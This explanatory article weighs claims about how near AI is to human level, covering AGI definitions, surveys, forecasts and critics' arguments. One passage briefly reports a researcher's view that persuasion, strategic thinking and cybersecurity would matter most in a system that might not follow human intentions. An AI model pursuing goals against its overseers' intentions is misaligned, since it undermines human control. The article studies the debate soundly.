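# Claims that AI is further from human level than people expect, and how experts' credibility is judged

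## What does it mean to say that AI falls short of expectations?

Human-level artificial intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Nobody has settled what "matches" and "most" should mean, and people who work on AI disagree about how far off it is. Some public figures say that today's systems are much weaker than the publicity suggests. Others, many of them at the companies that build the systems, say that human-level AI is a few years away or already here. Both groups include researchers with long careers and major prizes.

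A typical exchange took place in November 2026. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk, who has large investments in AI, wrote that superintelligence had arrived, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his reply of 22 November: "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and the companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

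LeCun's reply doesn't depend on whether the proof holds up. It has three parts that a reader can check separately: a statement about what the machines can do, a human standard to compare them with, and an expectation they have supposedly missed.

A Level 5 car, the top grade on the car industry's scale, could drive itself wherever and whenever a competent person could. Nobody has built one. Another user answered LeCun that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people do. Both statements can be true, because the existing services run only in areas and conditions that their operators choose. It also matters which AI system a claim is about. The program that worked on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't steer cars, and neither it nor the software that drives cars moves a robot's hand. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks repeats a comparison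 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who imagine that English had only the noun "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines. Almost anything one said about vehicles would then be true of only a small fraction of them. LeCun could fairly reply that this is his point, since one person can learn both mathematics and driving, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same.

LeCun's human standard is the teenager's 20 hours, which measures how fast someone learns to drive, not how well they drive afterwards. A third user objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The objection has some force, because a teenager arrives at the first lesson able to see, judge distances and guess what pedestrians will do. If LeCun had compared crash rates, he would have needed another standard, such as the average licensed driver, and might have reached a different answer.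 Learning speed is still a reasonable measure if one wants a machine that can take on an unfamiliar job.

The expectation was Musk's. He had used the word "superintelligence", and a system can fall far short of that and still be much better than most people suppose. Someone who had expected AI to be useless in research mathematics would have found the same week's news about it surprisingly good.

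Claims that AI is nearer to human level than people think also depend on which abilities are considered. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference in India that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He cited mathematics, where he said OpenAI's internal models had solved several decades-old problems after a few hours of work. But NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* also reports that he called AI abilities "spiky" and granted that the systems still fall short in common sense. He thought persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity would matter most in a system that might not follow human intentions, and success in mathematics doesn't establish those skills. Turner and LeCun barely disagree about what AI can do now. Both describe what researchers call jaggedness, expert performance on some tasks alongside failure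 on similar or easier ones, but they draw different conclusions from it.

### Capability, reliability and use

"AI can do this job" can be a claim about capability, reliability or use in the economy, and speakers switch between these meanings. Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, under good conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds when repeatedly given the same kind of task. Use in the economy also depends on the price, the law and how hard it is to check the work.

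A measurement from May 2026 shows how much these can differ. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a chosen level. That length is the model's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success.

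AI is capable of doing three hours of a programmer's work, at least on software tasks like METR's, but it isn't fully reliable, because an 80% success rate means that one attempt in five fails. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row to succeed, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

Whether a firm should use the model is harder to say, and the answer can flip while the model stays exactly the same. Suppose that each task costs a programmer three hours, that the model fails one in five, and that the programmer has to redo the failures from scratch. If she can check a result in one hour, the average task now takes 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 hours of her time, a little over half of what it took before. If checking takes two and a half hours, the total comes to 2.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 hours, and she would have done better to write the code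 herself. (The checking times are invented; the real ones vary a great deal from one kind of work to another.)

Much of the public disagreement is between people who interpret the claim differently. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. His statement is about capability and suggests something about use, but it leaves out how often somebody has to fix the result. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, is talking about reliability when he says that the systems "do stupid things all the time". Although R&D World (2026) presents the two men as opponents, Brockman concedes most of Marcus's point about reliability. He calls the technology "very jagged" and says that it still struggles with some very basic tasks.

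### Which AGI?

The standard is also ambiguous. People who say that AGI is here, near or nowhere in sight often mean different things by the term, so they can disagree about how close it is even when they agree about what the systems do.

On the most permissive definition, AGI has existed for several years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time were general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality is separate from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar, and there is then no obvious limit to what one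 can ask it to do. The argument is strong if generality is what matters in the definition. It also makes the arrival of AGI much less significant than most people imagine, since the models of 2023 constantly made mistakes.

Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, has also said that AGI has already been achieved. His test was whether an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step work by itself, could create an app that briefly goes viral and is worth a billion dollars before it fades. In the same conversation, he said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia. A listener who heard only that AGI had been achieved would have misunderstood what Huang thinks AI can do.

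Brockman's version is more demanding. R&D World describes it as AI that can match or exceed people on virtually any intellectual task, and Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there". He expects to get the rest of the way within a couple of years. The AI would still be uneven across tasks, but even its worst performance would be good enough for almost anything a person does at a computer.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and the public about the future, uses the strictest definition of AGI. For its panel, an AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition is strict mainly because it covers every such occupation. A system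 that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but lagged behind good teachers would not qualify.

LeCun's examples, driving a car and clearing a table, are physical tasks, so a machine could be hopeless at both and still be an AGI under the institute's definition. That will seem absurd to anyone who thinks human-level intelligence includes getting about in the physical world, but it may not matter to someone who mainly wants to know what will happen to office work.

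Other definitions depend on how a system learns. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI before companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet. He said it would be far more compact than people, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. Current models fall far short of that standard, no matter how many exams they pass.

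GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how the choice of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with Astra. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, much weaker models had already qualified. Ben Goertzel, another of the early AGI researchers, has used Astra and says that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, Astra is very useful and would still have trouble with the institute's test, which would require it to outperform strong professionals in fields unrelated to Goertzel's.

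People have reasons to make the definition of AGI either stricter or looser. Musser points out that the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance, in chess and then in Go, to keep machines outside it, and that the leading laboratories now have reasons to erase it. A sceptic can keep AGI out of reach indefinitely by adding requirements to the definition, while a company can meet it on schedule by dropping some.

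One way round the problem is to name a milestone that people could recognise from behaviour. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters who built the AI Futures Model, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This covers one occupation at one firm, so it could well arrive long before AGI in the institute's sense. Opponents would probably also find it much easier to agree that it had happened.

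### What researchers and the public expect

Judging whether AI falls short of expectations or exceeds them requires knowing what people expect. The evidence most often cited comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society in the field. For its panel report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. A university was the main affiliation for 67%, and a company's research arm for 19%.

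Of the respondents who answered, 47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development", which gives the 79% that the press reported. But only 36% of respondents, about 170 people, chose to answer the questions on this theme, so the 79% represents roughly 135 people. People who are annoyed by hype are probably more likely to answer questions about it, and Brooks, who chaired the chapter, warns of this bias. The statement also doesn't specify whose perception it means or in which direction that perception errs, so someone who thinks the public badly underrates AI should have disagreed with it too.

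Brooks takes the answers to mean that people overrate AI, and he is likely right about what most respondents meant. When a follow-up question asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% chose the answer that hype was driving its direction. But Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter of the same report, holds nearly the opposite view. He told Gizmodo, in *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best current systems, and that perception "lags about a year or two behind the technology". Brooks told the same reporter that public discourse is too ready to accept the hype. Both may be right, because Brooks was warning about predictions of what is coming "any second now", while Kautz was describing what the best systems can already do. Someone who last tried a free chatbot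 two years ago and has since read many headlines about superintelligence could easily underestimate current systems and overestimate what is coming soon.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that, in the AAAI survey, 76% of those who answered thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling means training the same kind of model with more data and computing power. Gizmodo says the percentage is based on all 475 respondents, but only 31% to 55% of them answered on other themes in the survey, so the number who answered this question may be smaller.

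The survey shows that a large group of mostly academic researchers doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI. News coverage tends to treat this as a vote on how far away AGI is, but a researcher can think scaling alone is "very unlikely" to work and still expect somebody to add the missing piece in 2028. AI companies aren't restricted to scaling, either. The survey also closed by early 2025, before much of what people now argue about had happened.

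The usual reference for the general public's views is Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). Pew, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and ran a separate survey of AI experts. According to a news summary, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, while 15% of the experts and 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited.

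Those questions were about whether AI's effects would be welcome, so these numbers can't show that the public doesn't grasp how good AI is, although people sometimes cite them as proof. Someone who thinks AI will soon do her job better than she does has good reason to be more concerned than excited, and she may rate its abilities higher than the experts do.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own groups a similar question about the next 20 years. It found that 57.5% of experts expected a positive effect, close to Pew's figure, as did 42% of the public, far above Pew's 17%. Public opinion may have improved between the surveys, but a likelier explanation for much or all of the gap is that members of the public who complete long forecasting questionnaires are unusual.

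But that survey also asked for numerical forecasts of ability. One question was when a model would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, with 80% success. The median expert answered 2030. The median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Participants also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, at a time when the record was an hour and a half. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published the Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only about 18 minutes below the experts'.

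So at least some of the public underrates the pace of AI in software, and the experts did little better on this question. This is only one measure, in a field where AI has had some of its clearest successes, so it doesn't show how well the public judges AI in general. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that ordinary people believe all the hype. The institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are rated 7 and electricity 8. The public's average was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. Over nine months, the experts' average had risen by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's had moved by 0.07.

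### Dates for AGI

The institute's panel has also given dates, which newspapers usually shorten to "experts expect AGI in 2050". Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists under the strict definition above. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens at all. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

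With the condition included, the typical expert's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% sometime in the later 2050s. Multiplying one median by another like this is only roughly valid. It is therefore too optimistic to quote 2050 as the date by which AGI will probably exist. But the date doesn't prove that AGI won't arrive sooner, since the same arithmetic implies about a 20% chance by 2039, 13 years from now.

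The wording also varies slightly. A footnote to the institute's own summary describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field performs much better than someone at the 90th percentile, so a panelist who had the footnote's version in mind would reasonably give a later date.

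Company leaders give much earlier dates for AGI. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel Prize-winning head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The far end of his range had moved forward by about six years in ten months. He still says that models don't keep learning after training, lose track of information over long tasks, and make elementary errors in reasoning. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments, economists and the public to take the subject seriously, so it is unclear how much of that urgency reflects his forecast.

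Other statements are vaguer. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026". "Could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 60%. It would be unfair to compare that phrase with the institute panel's median of 2050 as though both answered the same question, but newspapers often make such comparisons.

Wording explains only part of the gap. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed a good deal. Across all questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single "expert view" on AGI is therefore partly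 a product of taking the median.

People at companies may expect AGI sooner because their businesses have made big investments that have to pay off, as Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield. In the same article, Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered the more charitable explanation that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work at a company that is betting on them. On his account, the executives are sincere and were optimistic before they took the job. Neither explanation shows that they are wrong. His reasoning would also apply to academics, since someone who thinks current methods have reached their limits has less reason to leave a university for a laboratory that is scaling them up.

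### Scoring a forecast

Motives are hard to check, but forecasts are easier, as long as the forecaster gave a probability and everyone agrees afterwards whether the event happened.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person gives a 90% chance to each of a hundred different events and about 90 of them occur, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 occur, she is overconfident. A single event can't show which she is, because even a well-calibrated person's 90% predictions fail about one time in ten.

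The Brier score measures how accurate a person's probability forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all of the person's forecasts. Lower is better. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, they score (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens, and 0.81 and 0.36 if it doesn't. The bolder forecaster does better by 0.15 in the first case and worse by 0.45 in the second, so she has the better average only if such events happen more than 75% of the time. The baseline to beat is 0.25, the score of someone who answers 0.5 to everything.

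Squaring also means that forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

Most of the claims in this section can't be scored in such a contest. LeCun gave neither a date nor a probability. Brockman's "70 to 80% there" describes the share of the distance covered, and no outcome could prove it wrong. Hassabis gave years but no probabilities. The panel's forecasts can be scored, and one may already have a result. In the 2025 report by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems in mathematics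 that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. If mathematicians confirm the proof that Alpoge announced, the 60% forecast scores 0.16, while a 90% forecast would have scored 0.01.

It would be too soon to conclude that the bolder forecaster is better, partly because this is a single event. Another reason is that a question with a deadline of 2040 can come out "yes" on any day before then, but can't come out "no" until 2040 is over. Anyone who scores AI forecasts in 2027 will therefore see mostly things that happened early, which will make the people who expected fast progress seem more accurate than they may turn out to be.

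## On what grounds do critics say that AI is far from human level?

Few critics of AI give a date for human-level AI that anyone could check later, but they give reasons that readers can evaluate now. Most of the debate is about five of these reasons. Some concern current systems, some concern how companies build them, and one concerns the concept of AGI. They don't all support the same conclusion, and two give little support to the claim that AI is far from human level.

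### Test scores and general intelligence

The fullest case that human-level AI has already arrived is a 2026 essay in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, a group that includes two philosophers. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, which requires strong performance across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They observe that people judge whether a colleague understands something by talking to her and watching her solve problems, not by looking inside her head. In passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they say that no single test settles the matter but that evidence accumulates, and that machines should be judged the same way.

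Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out the three tiers of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The lowest is adequate conversation, the standard of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass as human by text. In a 2025 trial, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Chen and colleagues say that the best of these models have reached the first two tiers. They see no reason to require the third of a machine, because hardly any human reaches it.

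Much of their case consists of striking out other requirements:

- Models assert falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases.
- Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.
- Models start nothing unprompted, but an oracle that answered every question correctly when asked would still be intelligent.
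- Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's paralysis took nothing away from his intelligence.

Their conclusion is a conditional one, that if individual humans have general intelligence, then current language models have it too.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in *Nature* and at greater length on Marcus's website. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that researchers introduced the term AGI for systems with robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and companies can train their models for them, so high scores are weak evidence of how a system copes with something new. The three also say that two systems can produce the same answers by different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out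 photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason.

The pigeon example is weaker than it looks, because the birds did only one task and Chen and colleagues rely on breadth of ability. A study in which people and language models rated the reliability of the same news outlets is better evidence. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to stay confident. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a difference hidden beneath matching outputs, but the overconfidence is visible in the outputs, so a later model might not have it. Their economic evidence is the least relevant. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast,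 and firms can be slow to profit from a machine for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

Several philosophers went further and denied that behaviour could settle the matter at all. In a comment at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin revived the old example of a huge table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its answers there would converse perfectly and understand nothing. Maudlin grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe. The example proves that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but good behaviour could still be good evidence of intelligence in a machine small enough to exist, because such a machine can't have stored all its answers in advance.

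Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting the next word, so nobody needs to suppose that the models understand anything. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No computer could pass this test, since a program's mechanism always explains what it does. People would fail it too if neuroscience could fully explain their behaviour.

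Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, expresses the rule behind such arguments in terms of probability. Let C be the claim that a system has some cognitive ability, B its behaviour, and T a theoretical feature (say, the right sort of internal mechanism) that would justify inferring the ability from the behaviour. According to the rule, behaviour counts for nothing when T is absent:

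P(C | B, not T) = P(C | not T)

Someone who is certain that language models lack T will never change her mind, whatever they go on to do, but giving T even a modest chance would let her learn from watching them.

Evidence could refute the critics' claim about robustness, but mostly not their claim about hidden processes. Both claims are about today's systems. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, objects that they slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story makes the related point at Daily Nous that they define intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. An alien that could only talk by radio might well be intelligent without matching people across most of what they do. Chen and colleagues make a decent case that current models have some general intelligence, but a weaker one that the models are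 at human level.

In mid-2026, Marcus wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI won't come this decade and that we are "not even close". He uses the definition that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave that January, which requires a system to have all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to invent general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as the physical skill of elite athletes. AI probably is far from that standard, but so is every individual human, since no one person has all these abilities. The definition compares AI with the best that the whole species has done, while Chen and colleagues compare it with one person. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

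### A missing ingredient

Yann LeCun objects to the method used to build present AI systems. In 2025 he left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to pursue an alternative, so he has a financial interest in his opinion, as the executives he criticises have in theirs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his argument that present systems lack a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A system with a good world model can plan by imagining several actions, comparing the predicted results and carrying out the best one. A person makes the same kind of prediction when she sees that a cup near the edge of a table will fall if she pulls the cloth.

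LeCun argues that acting sensibly requires a model of the world, and that language models don't acquire one for the physical world, however much text they are trained on. He attributes this to language being easy to predict, unlike the physical world. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that next-word prediction does well in programming and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His own design, JEPA, learns from video and similar data. It predicts a more abstract description of the scene rather than every pixel, because most pixels can't be foreseen. He considers language models "not a viable path" to humanlike intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

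He also argues from quantities of data, as the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reports in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to 60 terabytes at roughly 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that comes to around 100 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in more data by sight alone than a model gets from a large part of the internet.

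The figures show that text isn't the only rich source of data, but they can't show that the visual data is necessary. Most of what the eyes take in each second repeats the second before, so bytes are a bad measure of how much there is to learn. People blind from birth also receive none of those 100 terabytes and are no less intelligent.

The best-known reply to LeCun, made by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among others, is that predicting text well requires learning about the world. Chen and colleagues add that a system has a world model if it can describe what would happen in altered circumstances, which language models can often do. But describing what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth is easier than catching the cup that falls, which takes precise predictions many times a second. LeCun seems to be right that current systems are poor at the second task. The reply is a good one for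 desk work, where he grants that the systems excel at code and mathematics.

LeCun's claim is easier to refute than most, because a language model that could competently run a robot in unfamiliar kitchens would refute it. Something like this may happen soon. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI systems in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. LeCun could answer that such a system was no longer a language model. He might be right, and then his theory would survive even though AI had moved closer to human level.

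Hassabis also thinks current systems are missing something, but his list is different. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called them "nowhere near" AGI and said that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he named gaps in planning and learning from a few examples, as well as the familiar ones in continuous learning, memory and reasoning. None of these abilities requires a body, so the gaps are relevant to office work in a way that LeCun's robot examples aren't.

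Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. He also said self-driving cars were "nowhere near done", partly because companies have moved the human from the driver's seat to a remote operations centre where passengers can't see them. This gives some support to LeCun's favourite example. A year later Karpathy sounded more impressed. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports a post in which he said the most advanced agents could finish in weeks what might have taken top professionals years. Those remarks don't contradict his earlier forecast, because a system can do years of programming in weeks and still lack something that AGI needs.

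### From "not by this method" to "not soon"

Suppose that LeCun is right and language models will never reach human level. It still doesn't follow that human-level AI is far away. By any given year, AGI could have arrived first through the present method or first through some other method, so

P(AGI by that year) = P(first by the present method) + P(first by another method).

LeCun's argument implies that language models have no chance of reaching AGI soon. To conclude that AGI is distant, one also has to show that other approaches are unlikely to reach it soon, and the weaknesses of language models don't show that.

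LeCun argues from the history of the field that human-level AI is far off. At Brown he said that AI has always turned out harder than people thought over the past 70 years. He predicted that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. The strength of this argument doesn't depend on language models. Hassabis doesn't accept it. He still thinks that something is missing, but his latest date of 2028 or 2029 implies that he expects somebody to find it quickly.

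Forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on how many breakthroughs are missing. Suppose that suitable breakthroughs come at random, on average once every five years, and that AGI follows at once after the last one. (The rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one.) If one breakthrough is missing, the chance of AGI is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%, within three years and 86% within ten. If two are missing, the chances are 12% and 59%. "One or two more breakthroughs" is therefore compatible with a wide range of forecasts, and even someone who is sure that two are missing could reasonably think AGI more likely than not within a decade.

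Talking about a "method" also assumes that the approach will stay fixed. At Davos, LeCun said that nobody would get to human-level intelligence "by training LLMs or by training on text only". But companies already train their chatbots on images and human ratings of answers as well as text, and they can add memory, video or parts of LeCun's own design whenever that is profitable. At some point people would have to decide whether the result still counted as a language model, but that decision would affect who gets the credit much more than when AGI arrives.

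Optimists also need an extra premise, because the present method could be capable of reaching human level and still take forty years to do it. Anyone who argues from "scaling works" to "AGI by 2030" has to say how much more scale is needed and who will pay for it.

### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her argument on the mistakes that language models make. She notes that in people, one skill usually predicts similar skills, so someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can also do primary-school sums. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she argues that this doesn't hold for language models, which can answer a question perfectly and then fail when someone rewords it, or get a simple sum about picking kiwi fruit wrong because it mentions that five of them were small. She takes this jaggedness as a sign that the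 models generalise poorly, and that whatever world models they have aren't like ours. Sutskever believes that these networks learn about the world, but he too said in 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Mitchell's conclusion is more cautious than LeCun's. She says the unevenness "arguably" comes from intrinsic limitations of language models, which would make it a fault of the method. Her firmest claim is that nobody can infer from a current system's success on one task how it will do on the next. She gives no date for AGI and doubts that researchers are much closer to accurate predictions about AI's future. Her claims about today's models are consistent with AGI being five years away.

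The strongest objection is that we should expect a mind built differently from ours to have uneven abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, calls this "strange intelligence". It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that no single scale captures it. A system with uneven abilities needn't be any less intelligent overall. Human abilities look even to us partly because we share the same gaps. For example, someone who can write a novel usually can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, though a calculator does this easily.

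If that is right, there is no single answer to how far AI is from human level. The objection then counts equally against claims that AI is near human level and claims that it is far away. Mitchell's practical point still holds. An employer doesn't care whether errors are strange or familiar, but she needs to know when to expect them, and with a human accountant she has a fair idea.

It is harder to judge whether the jaggedness will last, because individual failures often disappear. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a 2025 public conversation between Narayanan and Mitchell, describes a chatbot that drew an elephant when Mitchell asked for a room without one, then assured her that there was no elephant. One program wrote the text and another drew the picture, so the program writing the text had no access to the image. At about the same time, Google and OpenAI released models that handled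 both tasks, and Mitchell joked that she had to update her talk every three days. Narayanan described playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots, letting them choose first so that he won every time. When he asked how he had won, almost none of them worked out that he had seen their choice before making his own.

Optimists see a list of bugs that engineers are working through, while critics expect every repair to leave similar failures elsewhere. An experiment can distinguish between these expectations, and of the five arguments, Mitchell's is the easiest to test. Psychologists who study babies and animals vary a task in ways the subject hasn't met and rule out shortcuts one by one, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow these methods. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who compares the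 problem to first contact with aliens. Mitchell's argument would fail if new models kept their performance on variations that their makers had never seen, across many kinds of task.

### Slow spread into use

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are often counted among the sceptics, though they reject the label. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI in scale to the industrial revolution. They call it "normal" because they expect it to change the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference lecture from July 2026, divides this process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with them, and organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades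 and hasn't really started, even in software engineering, where coding agents have spread quickly.

His model is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. The benefits came when they realised they could take power wherever they needed it, and laid out the building around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

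This argument is a reason to think that the effects of AI will lag behind its abilities. It doesn't show how capable AI is or will be, so people misuse it when they cite it as a reason to think that human-level AI is far away. If a laboratory built a system in 2028 that matched people at every desk job, Narayanan could still expect most offices to look familiar in 2035. He says himself that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

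The comparison with electricity becomes weaker the more AI resembles a human worker. Electric motors didn't fit buildings designed for steam, but firms have already designed their jobs, offices and procedures for people. A machine that could do whatever a human employee does would fit in without a redesign. The comparison therefore works well for today's uneven systems but might not work for AGI.

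Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress feeds on itself. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it. Others give it high odds. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil put the chance of such an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that produces AI more competent than any human expert, at about 20%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Yet Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, so he too expects a long interval in the typical case.

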